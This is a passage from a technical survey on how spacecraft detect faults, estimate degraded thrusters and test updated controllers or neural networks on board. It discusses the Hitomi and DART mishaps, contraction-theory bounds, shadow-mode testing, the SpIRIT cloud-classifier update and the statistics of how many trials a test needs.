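If a spacecraft rejects an update, it normally keeps its old controller. That is sensible if the update was meant to save fuel, but it can be dangerous after a fault, because the old controller may no longer be safe either. The spacecraft should therefore check both the update and its current controller against the new range of possible models.

The spacecraft can also try a smaller change. Suppose the old rule in the thruster example was $u = -1.0x$ and the spacecraft has rejected $u = -1.8x$. The rule halfway between, $u = -1.4x$, passes for every $b$ from 0.6 to 1.2. Because this check takes little computation, the spacecraft can test dozens of intermediate rules. For a large neural network, each attempt might take as long as the first, so the spacecraft needs a time limit and a safe course of action if neither controller passes.

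## Detecting a wrong model and estimating a better one

A spacecraft detects that its model is wrong mainly from the residual, the difference between what the sensors measure and what the model predicted. Sensor noise, a faulty sensor and a real change in the plant can all produce the same residual, but they require different responses.

### Telling a model error from noise

Suppose a craft checks its speed every two seconds during a long braking burn. With a healthy thruster it should lose 0.040 metres per second per interval, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.002 metres per second. If the thruster drops to 80 per cent of normal thrust, the loss falls to 0.032 metres per second, so the residual is typically four standard deviations. The table compares three alarm rules over five checks, assuming independent, normally distributed errors.

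| Rule for raising an alarm | Chance of a false alarm in 10 seconds | Chance of noticing the weak thruster in 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Any residual above 3 standard deviations | 1 in 74 | Over 99.9% |
| Any residual above 5 standard deviations | 1 in 350,000 | 58% |
| At least three of the five above 3 standard deviations | 1 in 5 million | 97% |

Requiring several large residuals works well because a weak thruster affects every reading, whereas noise rarely causes large residuals repeatedly. Averaging has a similar effect. Over 25 checks, the noise in the average falls to 0.0004 metres per second, and even a thruster at 95 per cent leaves an average residual five times that size. Waiting for more readings delays detection, and the calculation fails if something such as vibration disturbs many readings in a row.

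Most spacecraft already compute residuals, because they estimate their state with a Kalman filter, which weighs each prediction against each measurement according to their expected errors. *Fault-Tolerant Spacecraft Attitude Determination using State Estimation Techniques* (2025) describes tests on the filter's residuals, both one at a time and in sequence. A common test statistic is

$$\text{NIS} = \nu^\top S^{-1} \nu,$$

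where $\nu$ is the list of residuals and $S$ describes how large they should be and how they vary together. The software raises an alarm when this number exceeds a threshold. By computing it separately for each sensor, the software can also find the one that disagrees.

As in set-membership estimation, a firm limit on the errors allows certain conclusions instead of probable ones. *Information-Driven Fault Detection and Identification for Multi-Agent Spacecraft Systems* (2025) gives a theorem of this kind for a group of spacecraft inspecting an object together. The test compares each craft's actual contribution to the inspection with its predicted one. A mismatch above the threshold proves a fault if the threshold is higher than the known limit for healthy craft. The theorem also requires the predicted contribution to be nonzero, since otherwise the test has nothing to compare.

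Even a correct alarm can leave a spacecraft in trouble. As Boeing's Starliner capsule approached the International Space Station in 2024, five thrusters triggered its automatic "fail off" logic, according to the NASA report quoted in SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure*. The Space Review reports that the capsule could no longer move forward and docked only after four of the thrusters were recovered.

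### Two missions that blamed the wrong source

Japan's X-ray satellite Hitomi broke apart in March 2016, less than six weeks after launch. The failure began with an on-board update to the estimate of its gyroscope bias, the rate of turn the gyroscopes show when the satellite is still. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) reconstructs it from telemetry and simulations.

After turning to a new target, Hitomi restarted its bias estimate with a setting that let the estimate jump briefly before star-tracker data corrected it. This time the star tracker stopped tracking almost at once, and the estimate stayed at 21.7 degrees per hour. The software therefore calculated that the stationary satellite was turning and used the reaction wheels to counteract the supposed rotation, which made the satellite turn.

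The star tracker resumed within about four minutes and gave the correct orientation. But the software rejected any star-tracker reading that differed from its own estimate by more than 1 degree, and the error, growing at 21.7 degrees per hour, passed 1 degree in under three minutes. The attitude software did not use the sun sensor, which could have shown the mistake. Hours later, the wheels neared their limit and the satellite switched to its thrusters. The thrusters' control settings were also wrong, and the satellite spun faster until, by JAXA's estimate, the solar panels and other parts broke off.

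NASA's DART spacecraft (the Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology, not the later asteroid probe) made the opposite mistake in 2005. When its estimated and measured positions differed too much, it discarded the estimate and restarted from its GPS receiver, whose velocity reading was wrong by about 0.6 metres per second. Each new estimate drifted until the software reset it again, about every three minutes. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* adds that a late, poorly tested change to the filter's gain had given measurements too little weight for the estimate to recover. The simulations before launch had assumed that the receiver measured velocity perfectly.

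DART wasted fuel correcting errors that did not exist, then hit the satellite it was supposed to approach. At impact it was closing at 1.5 metres per second, while its software calculated that it was 130 metres away and retreating. The collision-avoidance software used the same navigation data, so it could not prevent the crash.

Hitomi's rule treated every large disagreement between the sensor and the estimate as an error in the sensor, while DART's treated it as an error in the estimate. Neither rule used a third, independent measurement to decide which was wrong.

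### A limit on how far a healthy craft can stray

Kumar, Ibrahim and colleagues at Caltech combined detection, estimation and an update to a neural network in *Real-Time Learning Based Planning for Autonomous Rendezvous in Space with Actuator Loss* (2025). Fully optimising the approach can take too much computing for a spacecraft, so they trained a small network to imitate a planner that does so. The network receives 14 numbers, including the craft's position and velocity and the time left, and returns an acceleration along each of three axes.

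The network uses spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can increase the difference between two inputs. If no layer can increase a difference, neither can the whole network. Similar states therefore produce similar commands. If the planner's commands also change smoothly, engineers can use the network's error at a tested state to bound its error at nearby states.

Their detection method relies on contraction theory. A controlled system is contracting if any two trajectories that start in different states draw together exponentially. A small, steady error in the commands then cannot push the craft ever farther off course, because the controller keeps pulling it back. Kumar and colleagues prove that

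$$\|e(t)\| \le \frac{V(0)}{\sqrt{\underline{m}}}\,e^{-\alpha t} + \frac{\beta(\varepsilon+\bar d)}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\overline{m}}{\underline{m}}}\,\left(1-e^{-\alpha t}\right).$$

The terms are:

- $e(t)$ is the difference in position and velocity between a craft flown by the network and one flown by the planner.
- $V(0)$ is their difference at the start, measured with a matrix $M$ that can give some directions more weight than others.
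- $\underline{m}$ and $\overline{m}$ are lower and upper limits on the eigenvalues of $M$, which describe that weighting.
- $\alpha$ is the rate at which trajectories draw together.
- $\beta$ limits how strongly a command affects the motion.
- $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference between the network's command and the planner's.
- $\bar d$ is the largest disturbance added to the command.

The effect of the starting difference fades over time, and the effect of the continuing errors grows towards a fixed limit. Suppose both craft start in the same state, with $\alpha = 0.01$ per second, $\beta = 1$, $\overline{m}/\underline{m} = 4$ and $\varepsilon + \bar d = 0.0005$ metres per second squared. The limit is then $0.0005/0.01 \times 2 = 0.1$, so the positions can never differ by more than 10 centimetres. A larger difference would mean that at least one assumption had failed, perhaps because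 a thruster had weakened.

A craft can be faulty and still stay within the limit. If it commands 0.001 metres per second squared and gets only 60 per cent of that, it falls short by 0.0004. If the other errors are small, the total is still within the 0.0005 allowed, and the theorem does not reveal the fault. The same thruster could cause serious trouble later, when the craft needs to brake hard.

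Kumar and colleagues did not use this theoretical limit in their simulations and leave its use to future work. They started an update when the craft was more than 0.25 metres off course, a threshold they chose by experiment. Because the planner's trajectory would not be available in flight, the craft compared its position with a route it had calculated at the start by running the network in a fault-free simulation. The theorem supports using a threshold, but it does not show that 0.25 metres separates faults from harmless errors.

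The delay before such an alarm depends on the commanded acceleration. If nothing corrects the drift, a thruster delivering 60 per cent of the commanded acceleration takes the craft 0.25 metres off course in about 8 seconds at the simulated maximum command of 0.02 metres per second squared. At a command of 0.0001 metres per second squared, it takes nearly two minutes.

### Estimating lost thrust and adjusting the last layer

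After the alarm, the craft estimates how much of each commanded acceleration it is getting. For one axis, let $u_k$ be the commanded acceleration at step $k$ and $a_k$ the measured one. Least squares chooses the strength $\hat e$ that makes the sum of $(a_k - \hat e u_k)^2$ as small as possible:

$$\hat e = \frac{\sum u_k a_k}{\sum u_k^2}.$$

Suppose the commands are 0.010, 0.005 and 0.010 metres per second squared, and the measurements are 0.0062, 0.0029 and 0.0059. The estimate is 0.0001355/0.000225, or 60 per cent. If each measurement's standard error is 0.0002, the estimate's is $0.0002/\sqrt{\sum u_k^2}$, about 1.3 percentage points.

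Kumar and colleagues solve a larger version of this problem. They write the network's command as $u = \theta_a \Phi$, where $\Phi$ is the output of the trained layers and $\theta_a$ is an adjustable final layer, a 3-by-3 matrix. One least-squares fit finds the matrix that best fits the craft's recent motion, and another finds the correction that would return the craft to the desired motion. In the ideal case, strengths of 70, 60 and 80 per cent lead to corrections of 1.43, 1.67 and 1.25. The update changes only nine numbers, so the craft could check that each is within a stored range before using it.

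Multiplying commands by 1.67 compensates for a thruster that has fallen to 60 per cent strength, but it cannot restore the thruster's maximum force. The acceleration limit drops from 0.02 to 0.012 metres per second squared, and a larger command does not help once the thruster is fully open. The craft has to plan a route that needs less thrust.

Kumar and colleagues simulated a craft that had two hours to move from 100 metres away from a satellite in geostationary orbit to a point 5 metres away. They set its thrust to 70, 60 and 80 per cent on the three axes and averaged the final position error over 100 trials per case.

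| Case | Average final error |
|---|---|
| No fault | 1.33 m |
| Fault from the start, no adaptation | 24.79 m |
| Fault from the start, with adaptation | 3.05 m |
| Fault after 1,000 seconds, with adaptation | 4.29 m |

Adaptation removed about 93 per cent of the extra error when the fault was present from the start. This is a large benefit, particularly since the unadapted network already compensated a little by commanding more thrust as it fell behind. The result is much weaker as evidence of safety. An average error of 4.29 metres is uncomfortably large when the destination is only 5 metres from the satellite, and an average gives little information about the worst of the 100 trials.

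The simulated fault, a constant loss on each axis, was also exactly the kind that the update could represent. The least-squares fits included a penalty to keep noise from producing extreme values, but its weight was only $10^{-25}$, and Kumar and colleagues say it may not have been needed. Fits to real measurements would probably need more protection from noise. Kumar and colleagues leave other faults and disturbances to later work.

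When the fault began mid-flight, the spacecraft's distance from its original route kept growing even after the update, because the adapted spacecraft was flying a different route. An on-board system therefore has to calculate a new reference route after each update to determine whether the new model is better.

### What the data cannot show

If a thruster has not fired, every $u_k$ in the least-squares formula is zero and the estimate becomes 0/0, however much data the craft collects during that period. Software that penalizes large values, as Kumar and colleagues' does, can instead return an estimate of zero, because only the penalty affects the result. A working but unused thruster then appears to have failed. Penalizing changes from the last trusted value would avoid this, although the craft would still have no new information about the thruster.

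A biased sensor can look like a weak actuator. Suppose an accelerometer adds an unknown bias $b$ to every reading:

$$a_k = e u_k + b.$$

If the craft commands a steady acceleration of 0.02 metres per second squared and its accelerometer reads 0.016, the thruster may be producing 80 per cent of the commanded thrust, or it may be working normally while the accelerometer reads 0.004 too low. Every reading during the burn fits both explanations equally well. Turning the thruster off distinguishes them, because the accelerometer should then read zero if the thruster is weak and −0.004 if the accelerometer is biased.

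Varying the thrust doesn't expose every sensor fault. If the accelerometer multiplies the true acceleration by an unknown factor $s$, the craft can work out only the product $s \times e$ from its readings. If the thruster is at 60 per cent and the sensor reads 20 per cent too high, the craft will measure 72 per cent at every thrust level. In the earlier stopping example, it would start braking at 8.68 metres instead of 10.42 and hit the obstacle at 0.2 metres per second. It could find the error by tracking its distance to the obstacle with a camera or laser, if that instrument does not share the fault.

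*Fault-Tolerant Spacecraft Attitude Determination using State Estimation Techniques* describes two ways to recover from a sensor fault. The filter can leave out the faulty sensor and rely on others that measure the same quantity, or it can estimate a constant bias as an additional unknown. The Hitomi satellite was estimating a bias when its failure began, which shows that bias estimation needs good reference data.

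Control engineers use the term persistent excitation for commands that keep varying enough to reveal all the unknowns. Let $\phi_k$ list the quantities that multiply the unknowns at step $k$, so that $\phi_k = (u_k, 1)$ for the thruster and sensor bias above. The data are persistently exciting if, for some number of steps $N$ and some $\mu > 0$,

$$\sum_{k=j}^{j+N-1} \phi_k \phi_k^\top \succeq \mu I \quad \text{for every } j.$$

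Every stretch of $N$ steps must contain at least a minimum amount of information about every combination of the unknowns. A constant command fails this test because a stronger thruster and a higher bias could produce the same data, but switching the thruster on and off passes.

According to *Learning Safety Filters for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2021), persistent excitation makes the safety margin needed for model error shrink towards zero as data accumulate, but the margin for noise remains.

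### Informative manoeuvres and cautious ones

A cautious craft near an asteroid moves slowly and fires its thrusters gently, which produces poor data. Suppose a hovering craft has to measure the thruster that pushes it towards the surface, and can measure a change in speed with a standard error of 0.004 metres per second. To estimate the thrust with a standard error of 5 per cent of its healthy value, the craft needs a speed change of 0.08 metres per second. This takes four seconds if the thruster is healthy and accelerates the craft at 0.02 metres per second squared. If the opposing thruster then produces only 60 per cent of its healthy thrust, the craft will move 43 centimetres closer to the surface in total before it stops.

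A single eight-second firing would halve the error, but it would move the craft 1.7 metres closer, four times as far as a four-second firing. Four separate four-second firings would give the same accuracy without going beyond 43 centimetres, provided that the craft returned to its starting point between them, but they would take more time and fuel.

*Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates* (2023) points out that large or rapid test commands can also strain the hardware. *Near-Optimal Design of Safe Output Feedback Controllers from Noisy Data* (2021) notes that safe exploration cannot be guaranteed without some prior information. It starts from rough estimates with limits on their errors, and treats the test signal as an extra disturbance. If the outside disturbance is at most $w_{\max}$ and the test signal at most $\eta_{\max}$, engineers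 design the controller to tolerate $w_{\max} + \eta_{\max}$. A controller that can safely tolerate more than $w_{\max}$ can therefore use some of that margin for learning.

*A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2025) separates the search for an informative manoeuvre from the safety check. The planner starts with a conservative backup plan and looks for a detour that reveals more about the unknown parameters, without requiring the detour to be safe for every value they might have. Before the craft flies the detour, the software calculates a tube of possible positions around it and checks whether the detour is safe.

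Some information comes almost free during useful work. Ekal, Albee and colleagues (2021), in *Online Information-Aware Motion Planning with Inertial Parameter Learning for Robotic Free-Flyers*, developed a planner called RATTLE for Astrobee, a free-flying robot on the International Space Station. When Astrobee grasps a piece of cargo, its mass, moment of inertia and centre of mass can all change. RATTLE learns the new values on the way to the destination by minimising

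$$J = \text{tracking error} + \text{control effort} + \gamma\,\mathrm{tr}(F^{-1}).$$

Here $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much information the planned motion should provide about the unknowns, and $\mathrm{tr}(F^{-1})$ is roughly the total variance that would remain in their estimates. For a single thruster, $F^{-1}$ is the square of the standard error in the least-squares example. A larger $\gamma$ makes the robot vary its motion more, and $\gamma = 0$ gives the ordinary efficient route.

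Ekal and colleagues found that the extra motion improved the estimates in a detailed simulation and in a proof-of-concept demonstration with a robot floating on an air bearing. But the planner checks for collisions using its current best model, so an early plan may be unsafe if that model is badly wrong. Also checking plans against all the remaining models would reduce efficiency somewhat but remove this risk.

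*Safe Performance-aware Online Input Design* (2026) points out that planned commands may leave some parameters poorly tested even when the planner is rewarded for gaining information. Its method adds a small random variation to the commands. Under suitable assumptions, the uncertainty in every parameter then shrinks towards zero with high probability. The method's safety constraints are also probabilistic.

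As with the proofs that cover a set of models, safety need not depend on learning the true parameter values. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) proves safety under limited uncertainty without requiring persistent excitation. If the motion is informative, the parameter estimates also converge exponentially and the guarantee tightens. A craft near an asteroid could therefore delay its larger test firings until it has room for them.

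### Checking the diagnosis software

Ordinary fault protection compares individual signals with fixed limits, such as a maximum temperature. Model-based fault diagnosis compares the behavior of the whole spacecraft with a model of how healthy parts should work together. It is used to identify the faulty part, whereas the model monitors described earlier eliminate candidate models.

MONSID, a diagnosis system from the company Okean Solutions, represents the hardware as connected components. It can predict a reaction wheel's speed from the command, and can also infer from the measured speed the command that should have produced it. If the results disagree by more than a set tolerance, MONSID looks for the component that best explains the mismatch. *On-Board Autonomous Health Assessment*, by Mackey, Nikora and Kolcio, describes a version that stores the last several comparisons and reports a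 fault only when enough of them show a disagreement, much like the three-out-of-five rule.

Sometimes the available sensors can't show which of several parts is faulty. *Towards a Fault Management Analysis Tool for Model Centric Systems* (Kolcio, Prather and colleagues, 2024) calls such a set of parts an ambiguity group. A thruster and the only accelerometer that measures its effect could form one. Engineers can find these groups from the model's layout before launch, while they can still add a sensor. Building a diagnostic model for a small satellite's attitude control takes an experienced engineer three to four months, and so far users have applied MONSID only to fairly small systems.

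A diagnosis can be wrong because of an error in the model or in the reasoning engine, the program that compares the model with the measurements. In *Assurance of Model-Based Fault Diagnosis*, Chung, Fesq and colleagues (2018) therefore set out to verify the model alone, then the engine alone, then both together. If engineers tested only the combination, an error in one might hide an error in the other.

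Chung, Nikora and colleagues say the checks should measure correctness, coverage, speed, memory use, and the rates of false alarms and missed faults (*Assurance of Model-Based Fault Diagnosis Techniques*, 2019). They warn that without these checks, operators will have little confidence in the diagnosis and will often want to review decisions based on it, which removes much of the benefit of making those decisions on board. Nikora, Aleem and colleagues turned the work into checklists for future missions and prepared a test on ASTERIA, a small space telescope near the end of its life (*Demonstrating Assurance of Model-Based Fault Diagnosis Systems on an Operational Mission*, 2020).

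Mackey and colleagues compared the ASTERIA model with recorded flight data and found a mistake in how it predicted the interaction between the satellite's magnetic coils and the Earth's magnetic field. They replaced the predicted field with magnetometer readings. The diagnosis also revealed previously unknown faults, including the star tracker following false stars, though these had done no harm. NASA lost the satellite before the planned test in orbit, so the team ran the software on a ground copy of ASTERIA's systems, injected faults, and showed that planning software could respond to the diagnoses.

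A model update complicates this kind of diagnosis. If the spacecraft updates the controller's model but not the diagnostic one, the old fault will keep raising alarms and may hide a new fault. If it updates both from the same data, a wrong update can stop the alarms. In the example with the inaccurate accelerometer, both models would contain a thrust of 72 per cent, every prediction would match the readings, and the craft would still brake too late. New readings from the same accelerometer would also match, so an acceptance test for the new model needs a measurement from a different sensor.

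## Testing an updated model on board before it is used

Engineers on Earth can take years to test new software for a spacecraft. NASA JPL (2025) began testing an on-board planner for the Perseverance rover in October 2021 and put it to use two years later. A spacecraft that updates its own model after a fault may have hours or minutes. It can test the candidate only with stored data, new sensor readings and a procedure that engineers wrote before launch. A reasonable procedure has five steps:

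1. Keep the old version.
2. Run the candidate on live data without giving it control.
3. Replay stored cases with known answers.
4. Compare both versions on the same data.
5. Accept the candidate or restore the old version.

If the new weights lie inside a region certified before launch, the spacecraft can limit these tests to whatever the certificate does not cover.

### Keeping the old version

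A spacecraft should keep the old version of its model in separate memory, with a checksum that reveals whether any bit has changed. Storage space is rarely a problem, since a network with 2.5 million weights takes about 10 megabytes and a last layer takes a few kilobytes. Damage to the stored copy is a bigger concern. Labrèche and Mladenov report in *Open-Source Software in Space Operations* that radiation corrupted the file system on OPS-SAT, ESA's satellite for software experiments. As a result, one of four planned cloud-detection programs never ran in orbit.

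Restoring the old version means restoring its settings as well as its weights. If the old version reports "cloudy" for scores above 0.685, restoring the weights but leaving the threshold at 0.5 produces a different classifier. Errors in the state estimate can also remain after the model that caused them is replaced. If a candidate with a gyroscope bias wrong by 10 degrees per hour has fed the estimate for half an hour, the estimated orientation is 5 degrees off. Restoring the old bias does not correct that error, so the spacecraft also has to restart the estimate from a reliable measurement.

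### Running the candidate without control

In shadow mode, the spacecraft records the candidate model's predictions and commands but does not carry out the commands. AstroForge plans to use this mode for its Solo software.

Shadow mode is a good test of predictions. Suppose the thruster in the stopping example really delivers 60 per cent thrust, the active controller assumes 60 per cent, and the candidate assumes 80. During braking, the candidate predicts the craft will lose 0.016 metres per second of speed every second, but it loses only 0.012. Reasonably accurate sensors reveal the error within seconds.

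Running the candidate alongside the active controller, without letting it control the craft, is a poor test of its commands. Suppose the craft approaches an obstacle at 0.5 metres per second. The active controller starts braking 10.42 metres away, and the craft stops just at the obstacle. While the craft brakes, the candidate keeps proposing to coast because it calculates a stopping distance that is only three-quarters of the distance left. The log shows that the controllers disagreed and that the craft stopped in time, but not that the candidate would have hit the obstacle at 0.25 metres per second if it had been in control.

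In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) point out that spacecraft tests often use pre-recorded data, which cannot show how a controller's decisions change the states that follow. They recommend closed-loop tests, in which a simulator carries out each command and calculates the next sensor readings.

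A spacecraft could run a simple simulator on board, but the simulator must not rely on the candidate model to simulate the thruster. If it did, the simulated thruster would deliver the 80 per cent that the candidate predicts, and the spacecraft would stop in time in the simulation. The simulator should instead test the candidate at every thrust level that the measurements have not ruled out.

Running software in orbit without letting it control the spacecraft can also expose timing problems. Airbus found one on OPS-SAT while testing the code for HOPAS, a controller designed to keep learning in flight. *Enabling AI-in-the-Loop AOCS Algorithms on In-Flight Hardware* (Carrillo Barrenechea, Karsli Terjan and colleagues, 2023) describes these tests, which the team ran before adding the learning algorithm to the surrounding code. The controller had to run once a second, but fetching the sensor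 readings sometimes took longer. The team separated the two tasks so that the controller could use the latest reading available.

### Replaying stored cases

The few minutes of data after a fault cover only a few situations. Before launch, engineers can store examples of other situations, including rare and dangerous ones, together with the correct answers. The spacecraft runs the candidate model on these examples to check whether training has made it worse at handling any of them.

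*Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) describes a design for US Navy image-recognition software that includes a stored test set for this purpose. The software cannot measure its accuracy on live data, because nobody has supplied the right answers, so it relies on confidence scores instead. In the paper's experiments on rotated digits, these scores rose and fell with accuracy.

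The stored cases need to be varied. For example, a network trained on digits rotated by up to 10 degrees correctly classified all digits rotated by 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22 per cent of those rotated by 90 to 120 degrees. Testing it only on nearly upright digits would not have revealed the problem.

After a hardware fault, some stored answers are out of date. Suppose a recording shows that a healthy thruster slowed the craft by 0.040 metres per second in a two-second firing. If the thruster now produces 60 per cent of its original thrust, a correct model predicts 0.024 and fails the replay. Engineers therefore have to record the conditions under which each answer holds. When the thruster weakens, most answers for an image network stay valid, and so do recordings of the other thrusters, provided that nothing else has changed.

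### Comparing both versions on the same data

Testing the old version and the candidate on the same images ensures that neither gets an easier set. If the old version ran on Monday's images and the candidate on Tuesday's, the candidate might do better only because Tuesday's images were easier. When both run on the same images, only those on which one version is right and the other wrong help show which is better. If the versions are equally good, each of these images is like a coin toss. Suppose there are ten, and the candidate is right on nine. If the versions were equally good, the chance of the candidate doing at least this well would be 11 in 1,024, or about 1 per cent.

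Two controllers can't be compared in quite this way in flight, because each changes what happens next, and they have to take turns. InnoCube's neural network did better than the standard controller under the same mission conditions, but this was not a demanding comparison. *LeLaR* reports that the engineers had not put much emphasis on the standard controller's performance. The strictest accuracy that the satellite's original tasks needed was only 17 degrees.

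For HOPAS, Airbus planned to run the ordinary controller alone, then let the network learn for about a day in sessions of up to four hours, freeze its weights, and compare the average pointing before and after the learning. Conditions could change over that time, so alternating between the ordinary controller and the frozen network would give a more reliable comparison. The team did not complete this test. The satellite's file system became corrupted in June 2022, the recovery lasted all summer, and the team reduced its goal to checking the code.

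### Accepting the candidate or restoring the old version

Goodman and colleagues keep two sets of weights for each network, a reserve set and one that continues to learn. The new set replaces the reserve only if the new set meets the safety and performance standards and the reserve either fails them or, if the operators have allowed replacement for better performance, does worse than the new set. A person must also approve the change unless the operators have turned this requirement off.

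A distant spacecraft would have to rely entirely on the test standards to decide whether to use an updated model. Engineers should set these standards before launch. If both the current and updated versions fail them, the fallback controller has to take over.

After accepting the candidate, the spacecraft can keep running the old version in shadow mode and restore it if the old version's predictions turn out to be better. This takes few resources and is useful because the candidate, once in use, will lead the spacecraft into situations that neither version met during the test.

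### Early training in orbit

OPS-SAT's operators labelled 4,705 small images by hand, trained a network on Earth and sent it to the satellite to discard bad pictures. About 85 per cent of the images were bad, so a program that rejected every image would have been about 85 per cent accurate.

In a later experiment, OPS-SAT trained its own models in orbit, using data as they arrived, to detect when the camera lens needed protection from sunlight. Labrèche, in *OPS-SAT OrbitAI*, reports that one model reached an F1 score of 95 per cent and a balanced accuracy of 89 per cent. The fuller account is a 2022 conference paper, *OPS-SAT Spacecraft Autonomy with TensorFlow Lite, Unsupervised Learning, and Online Machine Learning*. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so a model cannot score well by always choosing the more common one. F1 is

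$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of positive cases the model finds, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of positive cases it misses. F1 gives no credit for correct negative answers, and it can be high for a useless model when nearly every case is positive.

Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues (2023) trained a cloud detector on board the satellite ION SCV004, as described in *Fast model inference and training on-board of Satellites*. They kept a large network fixed and fitted a final layer with 129 weights to 1,305 image tiles. One pass through the tiles took 0.091 seconds, and the detector reached an F1 of 0.956 on other tiles. The images and labels were prepared on Earth, so the flight showed that the computing was practical on board but did not test learning from the satellite's own camera.

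In another experiment, published in 2023, Mateo-Garcia and colleagues downloaded the satellite's own images, used them to retrain the network on Earth and sent the new weights back.

### The SpIRIT update

*Flight Demonstration of On-Orbit Model Adaptation on the SpIRIT Nanosatellite*, by Joukhadar, Ortiz del Castillo and colleagues, describes how they adapted a network that classified images as cloudy or not cloudy. SpIRIT, an Australian nanosatellite, trained the network on its own images without sending most of them to Earth. The satellite could send about 1 megabyte a day, and a full image took 6 to 7 megabytes. It could receive only about 100 kilobytes a day.

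The satellite ran the original network on 128 images over several weeks and sent down the scores, times and locations. On Earth, the researchers looked up the cloud cover at 36 points around each location in a weather database. They labelled an image cloudy if the average cover was above 20 per cent. If the cover varied too much between points, they downloaded a thumbnail and a person chose the label. Of the 128 labels, 101 came from the weather data and 27 from people.

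The researchers first tried to correct the old network's scores without changing its weights. They fitted a curve that converted each raw score into a probability, and moved the threshold for "cloudy" from 0.5 to 0.685. These adjustments can correct a network that labels images "clear" too often, but they keep the images ranked in the same order, so they cannot help if clear images score higher than cloudy ones.

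They then chose the ten images where the network's probability differed most from the weather data and sent labels for them to the satellite. SpIRIT trained only the network's last layer, going through the ten images five times. The researchers planned to test the new network on the other 118 images, in runs of up to 20, but received results from only one run before faults ended normal operations and cut off access to the computer.

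| Version | Correct out of 20 | Cloudy images correct (of 17) | Clear images correct (of 3) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old network | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.100 |
| Old network with corrected scores | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0.538 |
| Always answering "cloudy" | 17 | 17 | 0 | 0.919 |
| Updated network | 19 | 17 | 2 | 0.971 |

This is the clearest published example of comparing a model on the same data before and after training in orbit. But the ground team supplied the labels, chose the training images and judged the result, so SpIRIT did not update itself independently.

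### What the 20 images show

The updated network was clearly better than the old one on these images. It corrected at least 17 of the old network's mistakes and got at most one image wrong that the old network had got right. If the two networks were equally good, the chance of such a result would be less than 1 in 26,000.

The updated network looks much less impressive when compared with a rule that always answers "cloudy", a comparison the paper does not make. The network did better than the rule on two images, both clear, and worse on none, which would happen by chance one time in four if the two were equally good. The rule would also have clearly beaten the old network, correcting 16 of its answers and spoiling one.

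Joukhadar and colleagues checked their result by drawing new sets of 17 cloudy and 3 clear images at random from the same 20, allowing repeats. The 95 per cent interval for F1 ran from 0.919 to 1. Its lower end equals the score for always answering "cloudy", because one time in 27 all three clear draws are the image that the network got wrong. They also report that F1 stayed above 0.90 for almost any threshold, but a network that always answered "cloudy" would pass that test too.

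The old network also did unusually badly on these 20 images, getting 10 per cent right, compared with a reported 42 per cent for the full set. The full-set figures are given for 128 images, but the percentages fit only 98, of which 65 were cloudy and 33 clear.

All ten training images were clear. The selection method made this likely, because the old network's corrected probabilities were mostly close to 0.7. The probability could then differ from the weather score by only about 0.3 under full cloud, where the score is 1, but by about 0.7 under a clear sky, where the score is 0.

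After training on clear images alone, the network began to recognise clouds, and the score of one cloudy image rose from 0.456 to 1.000. One would expect such training to make the network label images "clear" more often, and Joukhadar and colleagues do not explain the result.

The mathematics makes it surprising. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the features of a clear training image and $p$ the probability of cloud that the network gives it. One step of ordinary gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes the raw score of another image $x'$ by

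$$-\eta\,p\,\big(\varphi(x)\cdot\varphi(x') + 1\big).$$

The score can rise only if $\varphi(x)\cdot\varphi(x')$ is below −1, so the features of the two images must point in largely opposite directions. SpIRIT used a method that scales the step for each weight separately, so the exact condition differs, but some features would still need opposite signs in clear and cloudy images, which is possible. Another possible cause is a common software mistake that lets a network's running averages keep changing during training even though its weights are frozen. A few kilobytes of data, containing the last layer before and after training, would have helped identify the cause.

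Until someone explains the change, the 19 correct answers are weak evidence that the same procedure would work again. An on-board acceptance test could include a simple check of whether the scores moved in the expected direction after training only on clear images.

### How many trials a test needs

Suppose the 20 images were independent and typical of future ones. One error in 20 is an observed error rate of 5 per cent, but the true rate could be much higher. The exact binomial method looks for the error rate $p$ at which one error or none would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

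$$(1-p)^{20} + 20\,p\,(1-p)^{19} = 0.05.$$

The solution is about 22 per cent. With 95 per cent confidence, the true error rate is no higher than that.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality for their certified regions. It works for any score between 0 and 1, not only for right and wrong answers. With confidence $1-\beta$,

$$\text{true error} \le \text{observed error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2n}},$$

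where $n$ is the number of trials. For 20 trials and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is 27 percentage points, which gives a limit of 32 per cent. For a single trial it is 122 points, so the result guarantees nothing.

| Trials | Errors | Limit from the exact binomial | Limit from Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 86% | 100% |
| 20 | 1 | 22% | 32% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% | 12% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.10% | 2.2% |

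The row with three trials applies to SpIRIT's clear images. The updated network got two of the three right, which is compatible with a true error rate on clear skies of 86 per cent.

To show with 95% confidence that failures occur less than once in 1,000 trials, the spacecraft must complete $n$ trials without a failure, where $(1-0.001)^n \le 0.05$. This gives about 3,000 trials, or about 4,700 if one of them fails. At one test manoeuvre per hour, 3,000 trials would take 125 days. A camera could take 3,000 images in under an hour, but the formula assumes independent trials, and these images would be far from independent.

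### Correlated data, wrong labels and repeated tests

Images taken one second apart show almost the same scene, so a network that gets one right will probably get the next one right too. Suppose the 3,000 images come from 100 passes over different places, with 30 images per pass. If all the images in a pass give the same result, the craft really has 100 trials, and the limit rises from 0.1 per cent to 3 per cent. For weaker correlation, statisticians often use

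$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

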